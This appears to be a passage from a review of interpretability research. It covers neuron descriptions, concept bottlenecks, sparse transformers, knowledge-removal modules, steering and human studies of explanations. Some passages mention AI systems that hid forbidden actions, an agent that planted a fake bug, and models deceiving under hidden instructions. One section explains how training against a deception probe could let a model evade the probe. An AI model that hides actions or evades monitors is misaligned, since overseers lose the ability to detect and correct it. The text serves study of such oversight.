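A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more exact figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

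inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a person who wanted to follow its computation would have far more to read.

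Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper, so the mixture is less arbitrary than it looks. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

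### The objections, and a test that could decide

*Media Monitor* also summarises the criticism quoted in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

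Tigges and colleagues published measurements three weeks after the report that make Potts's remark about a hunch harder to maintain. Hilton's objection still applies. A model could have a clear label on 90% of its neurons and still be almost entirely unexplained, because the labels don't show how millions of neurons together produce an answer. In Lipton's terms, such a model would be close to decomposable but far from simulatable, like a loan score made of several hundred decision trees that are each easy to read.

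A decisive test would have to use the descriptions together. Researchers would describe every neuron, then run the model with each neuron's real activation replaced by one predicted from its description alone. If the model still behaved nearly the same, the descriptions would contain most of what matters. If its behavior changed greatly, they would be missing something important. Running the same test with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and with random directions, would show whether neurons are the better unit to describe.

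Tigges and colleagues have done something like this for individual neurons. They removed a neuron, put back activations simulated from its description, and reversed 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. They simulated only strong activations. Small errors could also add up when every neuron is simulated at once. If an answer depended on ten neurons and each description were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time.

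The result also depends on which text the description is tested on. One neuron in the study fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would do well on random passages, because few mention tornadoes, but fail on a weather report that mentions them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. The test should therefore include unusual prompts, and ideally a rare behaviour that another team has trained into the model without telling the people who write the descriptions.

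### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Fully reverse-engineering a network would mean explaining all of its computation in terms a person can follow. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from this as their main goal.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's change of approach in December 2025. The team now works on problems directly related to making advanced AI go well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and checks its progress by experiment. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders help explain why it tests its progress this way. An autoencoder can have low reconstruction error and plausible-looking features but still perform worse than a linear probe, and researchers can find this out only by trying both on a real task.

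Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing internally when they acted.

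These reasons are about urgency and don't show that full reverse-engineering is impossible, but they do change what counts as success. A monitor that catches most attempts at deception is useful even if nobody understands the other 99% of the network. But without a general account of the model, the team that built the monitor can't work out in advance what it will miss and has to find out by testing.

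### No agreed measure of how much researchers understand

The central unsolved problem is that researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they have understood. The obvious measures all have serious faults, and without an agreed one, it's impossible to tell whether the field is nearly finished or has barely begun.

One measure is the share of an activation's variance that a method can reconstruct, which the first term in a sparse autoencoder's objective rewards. This measure can be misleading, as the J-space experiments show. In the naming test, about 93% of each concept's variance lay outside the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in only 5% of trials. A method could reconstruct nearly all of that 93% and still miss the part that the model's report depends on.

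Counting the neurons or features that have a description avoids this fault, but the count depends on how people divide up concepts and does not measure how the parts interact.

The rise in loss when researchers replace the model with their explanation of it is a better candidate, because it tests all the parts together. But the loss is averaged over ordinary text, so it can hide rare failures. Suppose a model has a dangerous behavior that affects one token in 100,000, and the explanation misses it, which adds 5 to the loss on those tokens. The average loss then rises by 0.00005. If the average was 2 to begin with, that is an increase of 0.0025%, less than a thousandth of the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues describe as modest. An explanation could therefore score almost perfectly and still leave out the behavior a safety inspector was looking for.

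## Can training constrain what a neural network represents inside?

Probes, lenses and descriptions of neurons are all applied to a network after it has been trained. Developers can instead train a network so that its internals are easier to interpret or restrict. Some methods name thousands of internal quantities in advance, while others don't directly specify anything about the internals. Training can reliably limit how a network's parts connect, and it can partly control where the network stores knowledge of a topic. Making an internal number represent only the concept it is labeled with is much harder.

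### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck network makes a prediction in two steps:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, is a deep network that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into scores for a list of concepts that people have named. The second part, f, is often a linear model and predicts the final answer from those scores alone. Training optimizes the accuracy of both the concept scores and the final answer, so someone has to label the concepts in the training data.

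The design lets a person correct a concept by hand. Suppose a network tells two bird species apart with the formula 4 × (wing bars) − 3 × (yellow breast), and a positive total means species A. In a photograph taken at sunset, the network scores wing bars at 0.5 and yellow breast at 0.8. The total is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so it predicts species B. A birdwatcher who can see that the breast is grey sets that score to 0, which raises the total to 2 and changes the prediction to species A. Nobody could make the same correction in an ordinary network, because none of its numbers stands for the colour of the breast.

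### Leakage

The correction works only if the scores contain no information beyond the concepts. Suppose the network gives a yellow breast 0.90 whenever the bird is species A and 0.99 whenever it is species B. Both scores mean "yes", so the network gets the concept right every time, but the second decimal place reveals the species. This extra information is called leakage. If a person replaces either score with 1, the information is lost and the final prediction may get worse.

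*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps identify men. This leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so an ordinary test won't reveal it. A better test is to try to predict the answer using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), standard concept bottlenecks classified blood cells accurately, but correcting their concepts by hand didn't help, which the paper attributes to severe leakage.

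Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 would remove any extra information carried in the decimals, but a list of named concepts rarely contains everything the task needs. Many designs therefore let extra information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that blocking that information can make predictions substantially worse.

Leakage scores can also be misleading. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a score for how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed such a score for four designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, the worst design 0.108, and one called ECBM 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts leaked little but didn't explain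 its predictions.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Early concept bottlenecks for text were small-scale. One had to query GPT-4 several times for every text, which limited its tests to 250 samples per dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) removed the need for these queries, handled datasets of over 500,000 samples and extended concept bottlenecks to text generation. *Concept Layers* (2025) argues that these models were still built for particular tasks and took their concepts from another language model.

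The company Guide Labs has since trained a general language model with a bottleneck from the start. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the design. The released model, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents, has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 that it discovered during training, and a residual for whatever is left over. The score of each possible next word is a sum:

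score of word y = Σ (activation of concept i) × (vᵢ · w_y) + (residual · w_y)

Here vᵢ is the learned vector of concept i and w_y is the vector of the word. This breakdown is exact, as in a GAM, but the activations come from a transformer that nobody can interpret.

Labelling every token would be impractical, so the labels cover whole chunks of text. If the model gives the concept "legal" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at the three tokens of a chunk, the probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training compares this probability with the chunk's label. Another loss term penalises discovered concepts that duplicate the named ones.

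The bottleneck seems to reduce performance only slightly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared networks with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power and found a small, roughly constant penalty. Guide Labs reports that the finished model outperforms LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two older models of similar size, with less training. It still performs far below the best current models.

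It is less clear how much of the model the named concepts explain. According to Guide Labs, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, but this figure includes the discovered concepts, which have no names in advance. The measure also adds up absolute values. If the named concepts contributed +5 to a word's score, the discovered ones −5 and the residual +1, the measure would attribute 10/11, or 91%, to concepts, even though the net score came entirely from the residual. Deleting the residual is a more direct test, and it had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

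Because the scores are sums, a user can also suppress a concept by subtracting its contribution. But when the researchers subtracted the whole contribution of "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. The researchers now subtract only the positive contributions.

### Transformers with few connections

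Developers can also restrict a network's connections instead of naming concepts, and then see what it learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had just a few connections.

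To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of internal parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

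The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the open brackets over all the tokens so far, rather than counting them, and compares the average with a threshold. In ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2, while a flat list with one has 0.1. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence than circuit size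 because the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions. Gao and colleagues have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Even in a small model, a researcher needed about a day to work out one circuit.

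In weight-sparse transformers, individual weights may be interpretable as well as circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary transformers. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

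### Knowledge that developers can switch off

A developer may want to keep certain knowledge out of a model more than they want to interpret it. Knowledge of virology, for instance, can help people make vaccines or weapons. Training one model with virology texts and another without them would work, but each additional combination of topics would need another expensive training run.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get a similar result from one run. Their method, GRAM, came out of the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every MLP layer:

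output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On virology texts, training always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half in the main experiment). On general texts, training always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core works well with or without a module on. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model learned from the virology texts.

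The researchers measure the result with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology texts as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ratio stays above zero because general language skills help with any text. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and separately trained models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separately trained models scored 0.65.

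They then trained models with 800 million parameters on real texts about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to separate training. To check that the knowledge was gone and not just hidden, they trained each model briefly on about half a million tokens from a removed topic. GRAM resisted this training about as well as a model that had never seen the topic. For a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, the same training restored most of what the method had seemed to remove.

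GRAM has a clear advantage when labels are missing. With only half the training data labelled, leaving out the labelled texts gave a ratio of 0.85 on the removed topics, since the model still learned from the unlabelled ones. GRAM reached 0.60, probably because once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. With complete labels, a simpler method that adds small adapters to a finished model did about as well as GRAM.

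The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on removed topics. Roland and colleagues note, however, that larger models still predict those topics better than smaller ones in absolute terms. They measured only text prediction and don't know how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and it warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from documents a user supplies. One reply, in a discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, was that a developer could still monitor those documents.

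GRAM's modules are no easier to interpret than the rest of the network. GRAM offers a kind of what *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) calls controllability, meaning that people can reliably change a model's behaviour without understanding how the model produces it.

### Adding a trait in training to keep it out

Steering controls a model through a single direction in its activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find such directions for traits like sycophancy, or insincere flattery. Given a description of the trait, the program generates prompts that encourage or discourage it, records the activations h during the responses, and subtracts one average from the other:

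v = average h with the trait − average h without it

Adding a multiple of the vector v to a model's activations as it writes causes it to flatter the user. An activation's projection onto v can also predict flattery before the response begins.

Training can produce such traits by accident. When the researchers trained two open models on wrong answers to maths problems, the models became more sycophantic, more likely to make things up, and even malicious in unrelated conversations. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed the change but made the models less capable.

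The alternative is to add the vector v during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose the model could fit the wrong answers by shifting its activations 2 units along v. Ordinary training would change the weights to produce that shift. If the program adds 2v itself, the shift is already there, so there is no need to change the weights to produce it. Once the program stops adding 2v, the shift disappears. Anthropic, which compares this to a vaccine, found that it limited the traits with little or no loss on a general knowledge test.

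Steering during training does reduce how much a model learns from useful training data. In a follow-up experiment, researchers taught a model 1,000 facts about recent events. It then answered 93% of questions about them correctly, but it also became more likely to make things up. Steering after training brought fabrication back to its original level but lowered accuracy on the questions to 37%. Steering during training reduced fabrication by the same amount, with accuracy at 79%.

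A related method, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), needs no access to activations. Its training examples include an added instruction to show the unwanted trait. If all the example answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" teaches the model to use capitals but to still answer in English when the instruction is removed. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

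However, traits can be hard to separate. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes an experiment in which inoculating a model against playfulness also made it learn less empathy. It also cites evidence that a fixed instruction can tie traits to features of the prompt. An unwanted trait might then return when a user writes something similar.

### Training on what a model would say if interrupted

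*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced counterfactual reflection training, which specifies no internal direction, to test a prediction. Experiments with the Jacobian lens suggest that a model reasons silently with representations of words it could say. If so, changing what the model would say about a situation should change how it behaves there.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random point in each one. They then asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles from the text and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. They computed the loss only on the reflection, so training never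 directly rewarded better behaviour on the task.

The model then took two tests that did not ask it to reflect. In one, it had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. In the other, it received a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Another language model graded the answers from 0, for openly disclosing the problem, to 1, for full deception. The researchers repeated both tests after removing the lens vectors that had become more active for words about ethics and reflection, such as "ethical" and "truth".

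| Test | Model | Average score | Score with vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fake bug | After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instruction | After reflection training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fake bug, removing 176 vectors undid most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, so the effect doesn't look like general damage. The second test, where lower scores are better, is less clear. Removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's score by 0.10. The trained model was still better by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before the removal, so most of the improvement on that test seems to depend on something other than the removed vectors.

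### The objection to training against one's own measurements

Many researchers think developers should avoid training a model to score well on the tools used to inspect it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The model's answer depends on their sum, and a probe for deception reads only the first. A deceptive answer produces the activation (1, 0), so the probe reads 1. The developer adds the probe's reading to the loss. Training could lower the reading by making the answer honest or by changing the activation to (0, 1). The second change leaves the answer as deceptive as before, but the probe reads 0 and the developer can no longer use it to detect the deception. If deception helps with the task, this change may lower the total loss more than honesty would.

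A real activation has thousands of numbers, which gives training many more ways to do this. Critics have called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", and an online discussion of *Steerling-8B* applied the phrase to that model. The model's training rewards concept activations that match the labels, so the concepts might match their labels without affecting what the model writes.

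One reply is that restricting a network's structure is different from getting a good reading on a probe. A weight of zero carries no signal, however the network was trained, and deleting a GRAM module removes everything stored in it. In the Guide Labs model, the concepts and the residual add up to the score by construction, so if deleting the residual changes little, the concepts must contribute to the score. But this answers only half of the objection. The structure guarantees that a concept called "legal" affects the output, but not that it carries only legal meaning, and leakage shows that it can carry other information too.

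Another reply is that some of these methods leave the measurement out of the loss. Reflection training uses ordinary text, and the researchers applied the lens only after training. Preventative steering adds a vector but does not reward the model for a low reading along it. Leaving the measurement out makes the problem less likely, but training could still change how the model represents a trait, and a vector computed earlier would then miss the trait.

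Developers can also hold back some tests, just as they hold back test data. In the best tests, they change the model and observe its behaviour. For example, briefly retraining on removed topics exposed flaws in an erasure method that had scored well on the ordinary measure. Correcting concepts by hand and predicting mistakes from a circuit serve the same purpose.

A held-back test loses its value if developers keep retraining until a model passes it. Picking the best of 20 finished models by their lens readings also favours models whose problems the lens misses, but the effect is far weaker than when the readings are part of the loss, because there are only 20 models to choose from. The main unsolved problem is predicting how much developers can train or select on a measurement before a good reading stops being evidence of a good model.

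## Do readable models and explanations help the people who use them?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by showing people the same predictions with and without the explanation and comparing their decisions. People get better at predicting a model's output if the model is small and they can see its internals. Their decisions improve less often, and explanations have done little to reliably protect people from a model's mistakes.

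### A visible model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The two-fact model started with a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The two models' rounded predictions agreed on all but one of the test apartments, so the groups differed almost only in how the model was presented to them.

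In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten New York apartments and learned their real prices. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the small model's coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. Their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups with a model, judging from the reported test statistic.

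On ordinary apartments, however, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the large, hidden model. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than they were. People with any version of the model still did better than people without one.

Showing people the model's coefficients did harm when the model made a large mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms added $1.05 million to its predicted price. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same result.

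### Did the coefficients distract people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain this as information overload, in which people busy with coefficients fail to notice an odd apartment. Anchoring could also have contributed, because participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the coefficients had guessed high, while the others seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

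In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, visible coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers also measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

A value of 0.5 means the person went halfway. The average did not differ significantly between the small, visible model and the large, hidden one.

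The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people. They no longer guessed the model's prediction. Half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated predictions, by roughly 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant. This fits the overload explanation, but people who saw the warning were also told to take the layout into account. That might have removed the difference even if it had another cause, such as greater trust in a price whose calculation they could see.

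### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might be better than lay people at noticing a model's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

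One of the biases was to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmap then highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without a model. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
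|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmap improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone only about two-thirds of the harm. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that the model is using it to estimate age.

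### Newer experiments with doctors

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that explains its predictions much as a dermatologist would, by naming the visible signs of melanoma and marking where they are. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the system's predictions and then with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Because the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, on the same images, some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

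Adding an explanation to a model's predictions doesn't always make people measurably more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

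Written step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain among doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 published cases to 101 American radiologists. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone, and doctors who received it accepted 63% to 80% of GPT-4's wrong first choices.

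Doctors accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw the bare diagnosis. These figures don't clearly support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped doctors spot errors. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The doctors' advantage from seeing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but it was not significant in a smaller analysis of cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

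### Explanations that persuade and explanations that can be checked

An explanation that makes people follow a model more often can leave their accuracy unchanged. If a is the share of questions on which the model is right, then

accuracy = a · (share of right answers that people accept) + (1 − a) · (share of wrong answers that people correct).

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and people accept 85% of its right answers and correct 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept 95% of the right answers but correct only 20% of the wrong ones, their accuracy is still 80%, although they now agree with the model on 92% of questions instead of 76%.

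In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People who read explanations relied more on both right and wrong predictions. Differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the predictions, but less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, which was not significant.

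*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People answered 48.5% of the questions correctly when they saw only a model's answers, and 72.5% when they also saw explanations written by a language model. The model was right on 60% of the questions. People with explanations accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, which gives the 72.5% (0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5%). The reported statistics imply only about 80 to 90 participants, but the effect is large.

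One plausible reason is that people can check an argument about a logic question using the question alone, but can't confirm from a student's file whether the student passed. This can't be the whole reason, because people given expert explanations of the same logic questions scored only 55.5%.

### Training a model to write explanations that help

Developers can also train a language model on the decisions that people make after reading its explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, for the task of telling whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. They collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers who had read a text and a list of things to look for. They then trained small networks to predict those decisions, and rewarded the language model Qwen 3.6 for lists that the networks predicted were likely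 to lead people to the correct answer.

In a test with 1,277 people, accuracy was 50.2% with the text alone, 51.2% with Qwen's ordinary explanations and 63.8% with the newly trained ones. With explanations trained on readers' preferences, accuracy was at most 55.2%. In a second task, identifying a politician's party from a speech, accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone and 61.7% with the new method.

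The gain seems to come largely from hints about the answer. For texts written by AI, 81.4% of the new explanations pointed to signs people associate with AI, compared with fewer than 40% for every other method. No group saw the model's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether these explanations work better than the verdict alone. The reward depended only on whether the reader's decision was likely to be correct, not on whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

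### Feedback, and the effect of random highlights

People may need practice to learn when an explanation indicates a reliable prediction. A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed those studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of them.

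When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the difference could come from differences between the tasks. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still didn't improve accuracy, though 26 cases may be too few to learn from.

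In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions. They prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the prediction cannot help a perfect reasoner who has both. It can help real people only if they have missed something in the input. They recommend first checking how well people decide without explanations, since people may already decide well enough that an explanation would add little.

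Their reanalysis of two older experiments shows why it is not enough to compare people who see explanations with people who see none. Highlighting the words that LIME marked as important raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanation. In the other experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

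### Developers, professionals and people affected by a decision

The coefficients that distracted participants in the apartment experiments were useful to the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from them that the model overpriced extra bathrooms, and they used this fault to design the three-bathroom apartment. A developer can spend hours looking for such faults and testing each suspicion, while a professional has to decide, often quickly, whether to overrule the model in one case. Evidence about whether readable models help one group therefore doesn't show whether they help the other.

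There is little experimental evidence on whether explanations help developers. Guo and colleagues used a language model, not a person, as an auditor and tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder helped it recognise another language model trained on toxic comments. Showing it the top five features raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points.

A person affected by a decision has different questions, such as whether to contest it and what to change before reapplying. In the closest study to this situation, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 lay people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. This result may be relevant to patients who read their own reports, but not to a rejected borrower. To test an explanation for borrowers, researchers could ask them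 what they would change in their files, make those changes and rerun the model.

### Few studies measure whether decisions improve

Researchers still can't predict when an explanation will improve a decision, partly because few studies measure whether it does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and one of those was a survey of clinicians' opinions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies. Only two gave clinicians explanations, and none tested whether clinicians understood them or decided differently because of them.

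Users' opinions of models and explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. Advice with an explanation influenced them no more than advice alone, and how useful they said the explanations were was unrelated to whether their prescriptions changed. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) adapted the form of an additive model to individual users' needs in an experiment with 108 people. The adaptation did not significantly improve the insights users drew from the model, and they reported a strong understanding with or without it. The experiment did not test whether they made better decisions.

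Even a study that scores the accuracy of people's decisions can instead measure how often they agree with the advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. A more informative trial would include wrong advice about as often as it occurs in practice, and would compare the real explanation with a meaningless one and with a prediction alone. It would also give feedback to a random half of the participants and run long enough for them to learn from it.

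## What does inspecting a model show that studying its outcomes does not, and the reverse?

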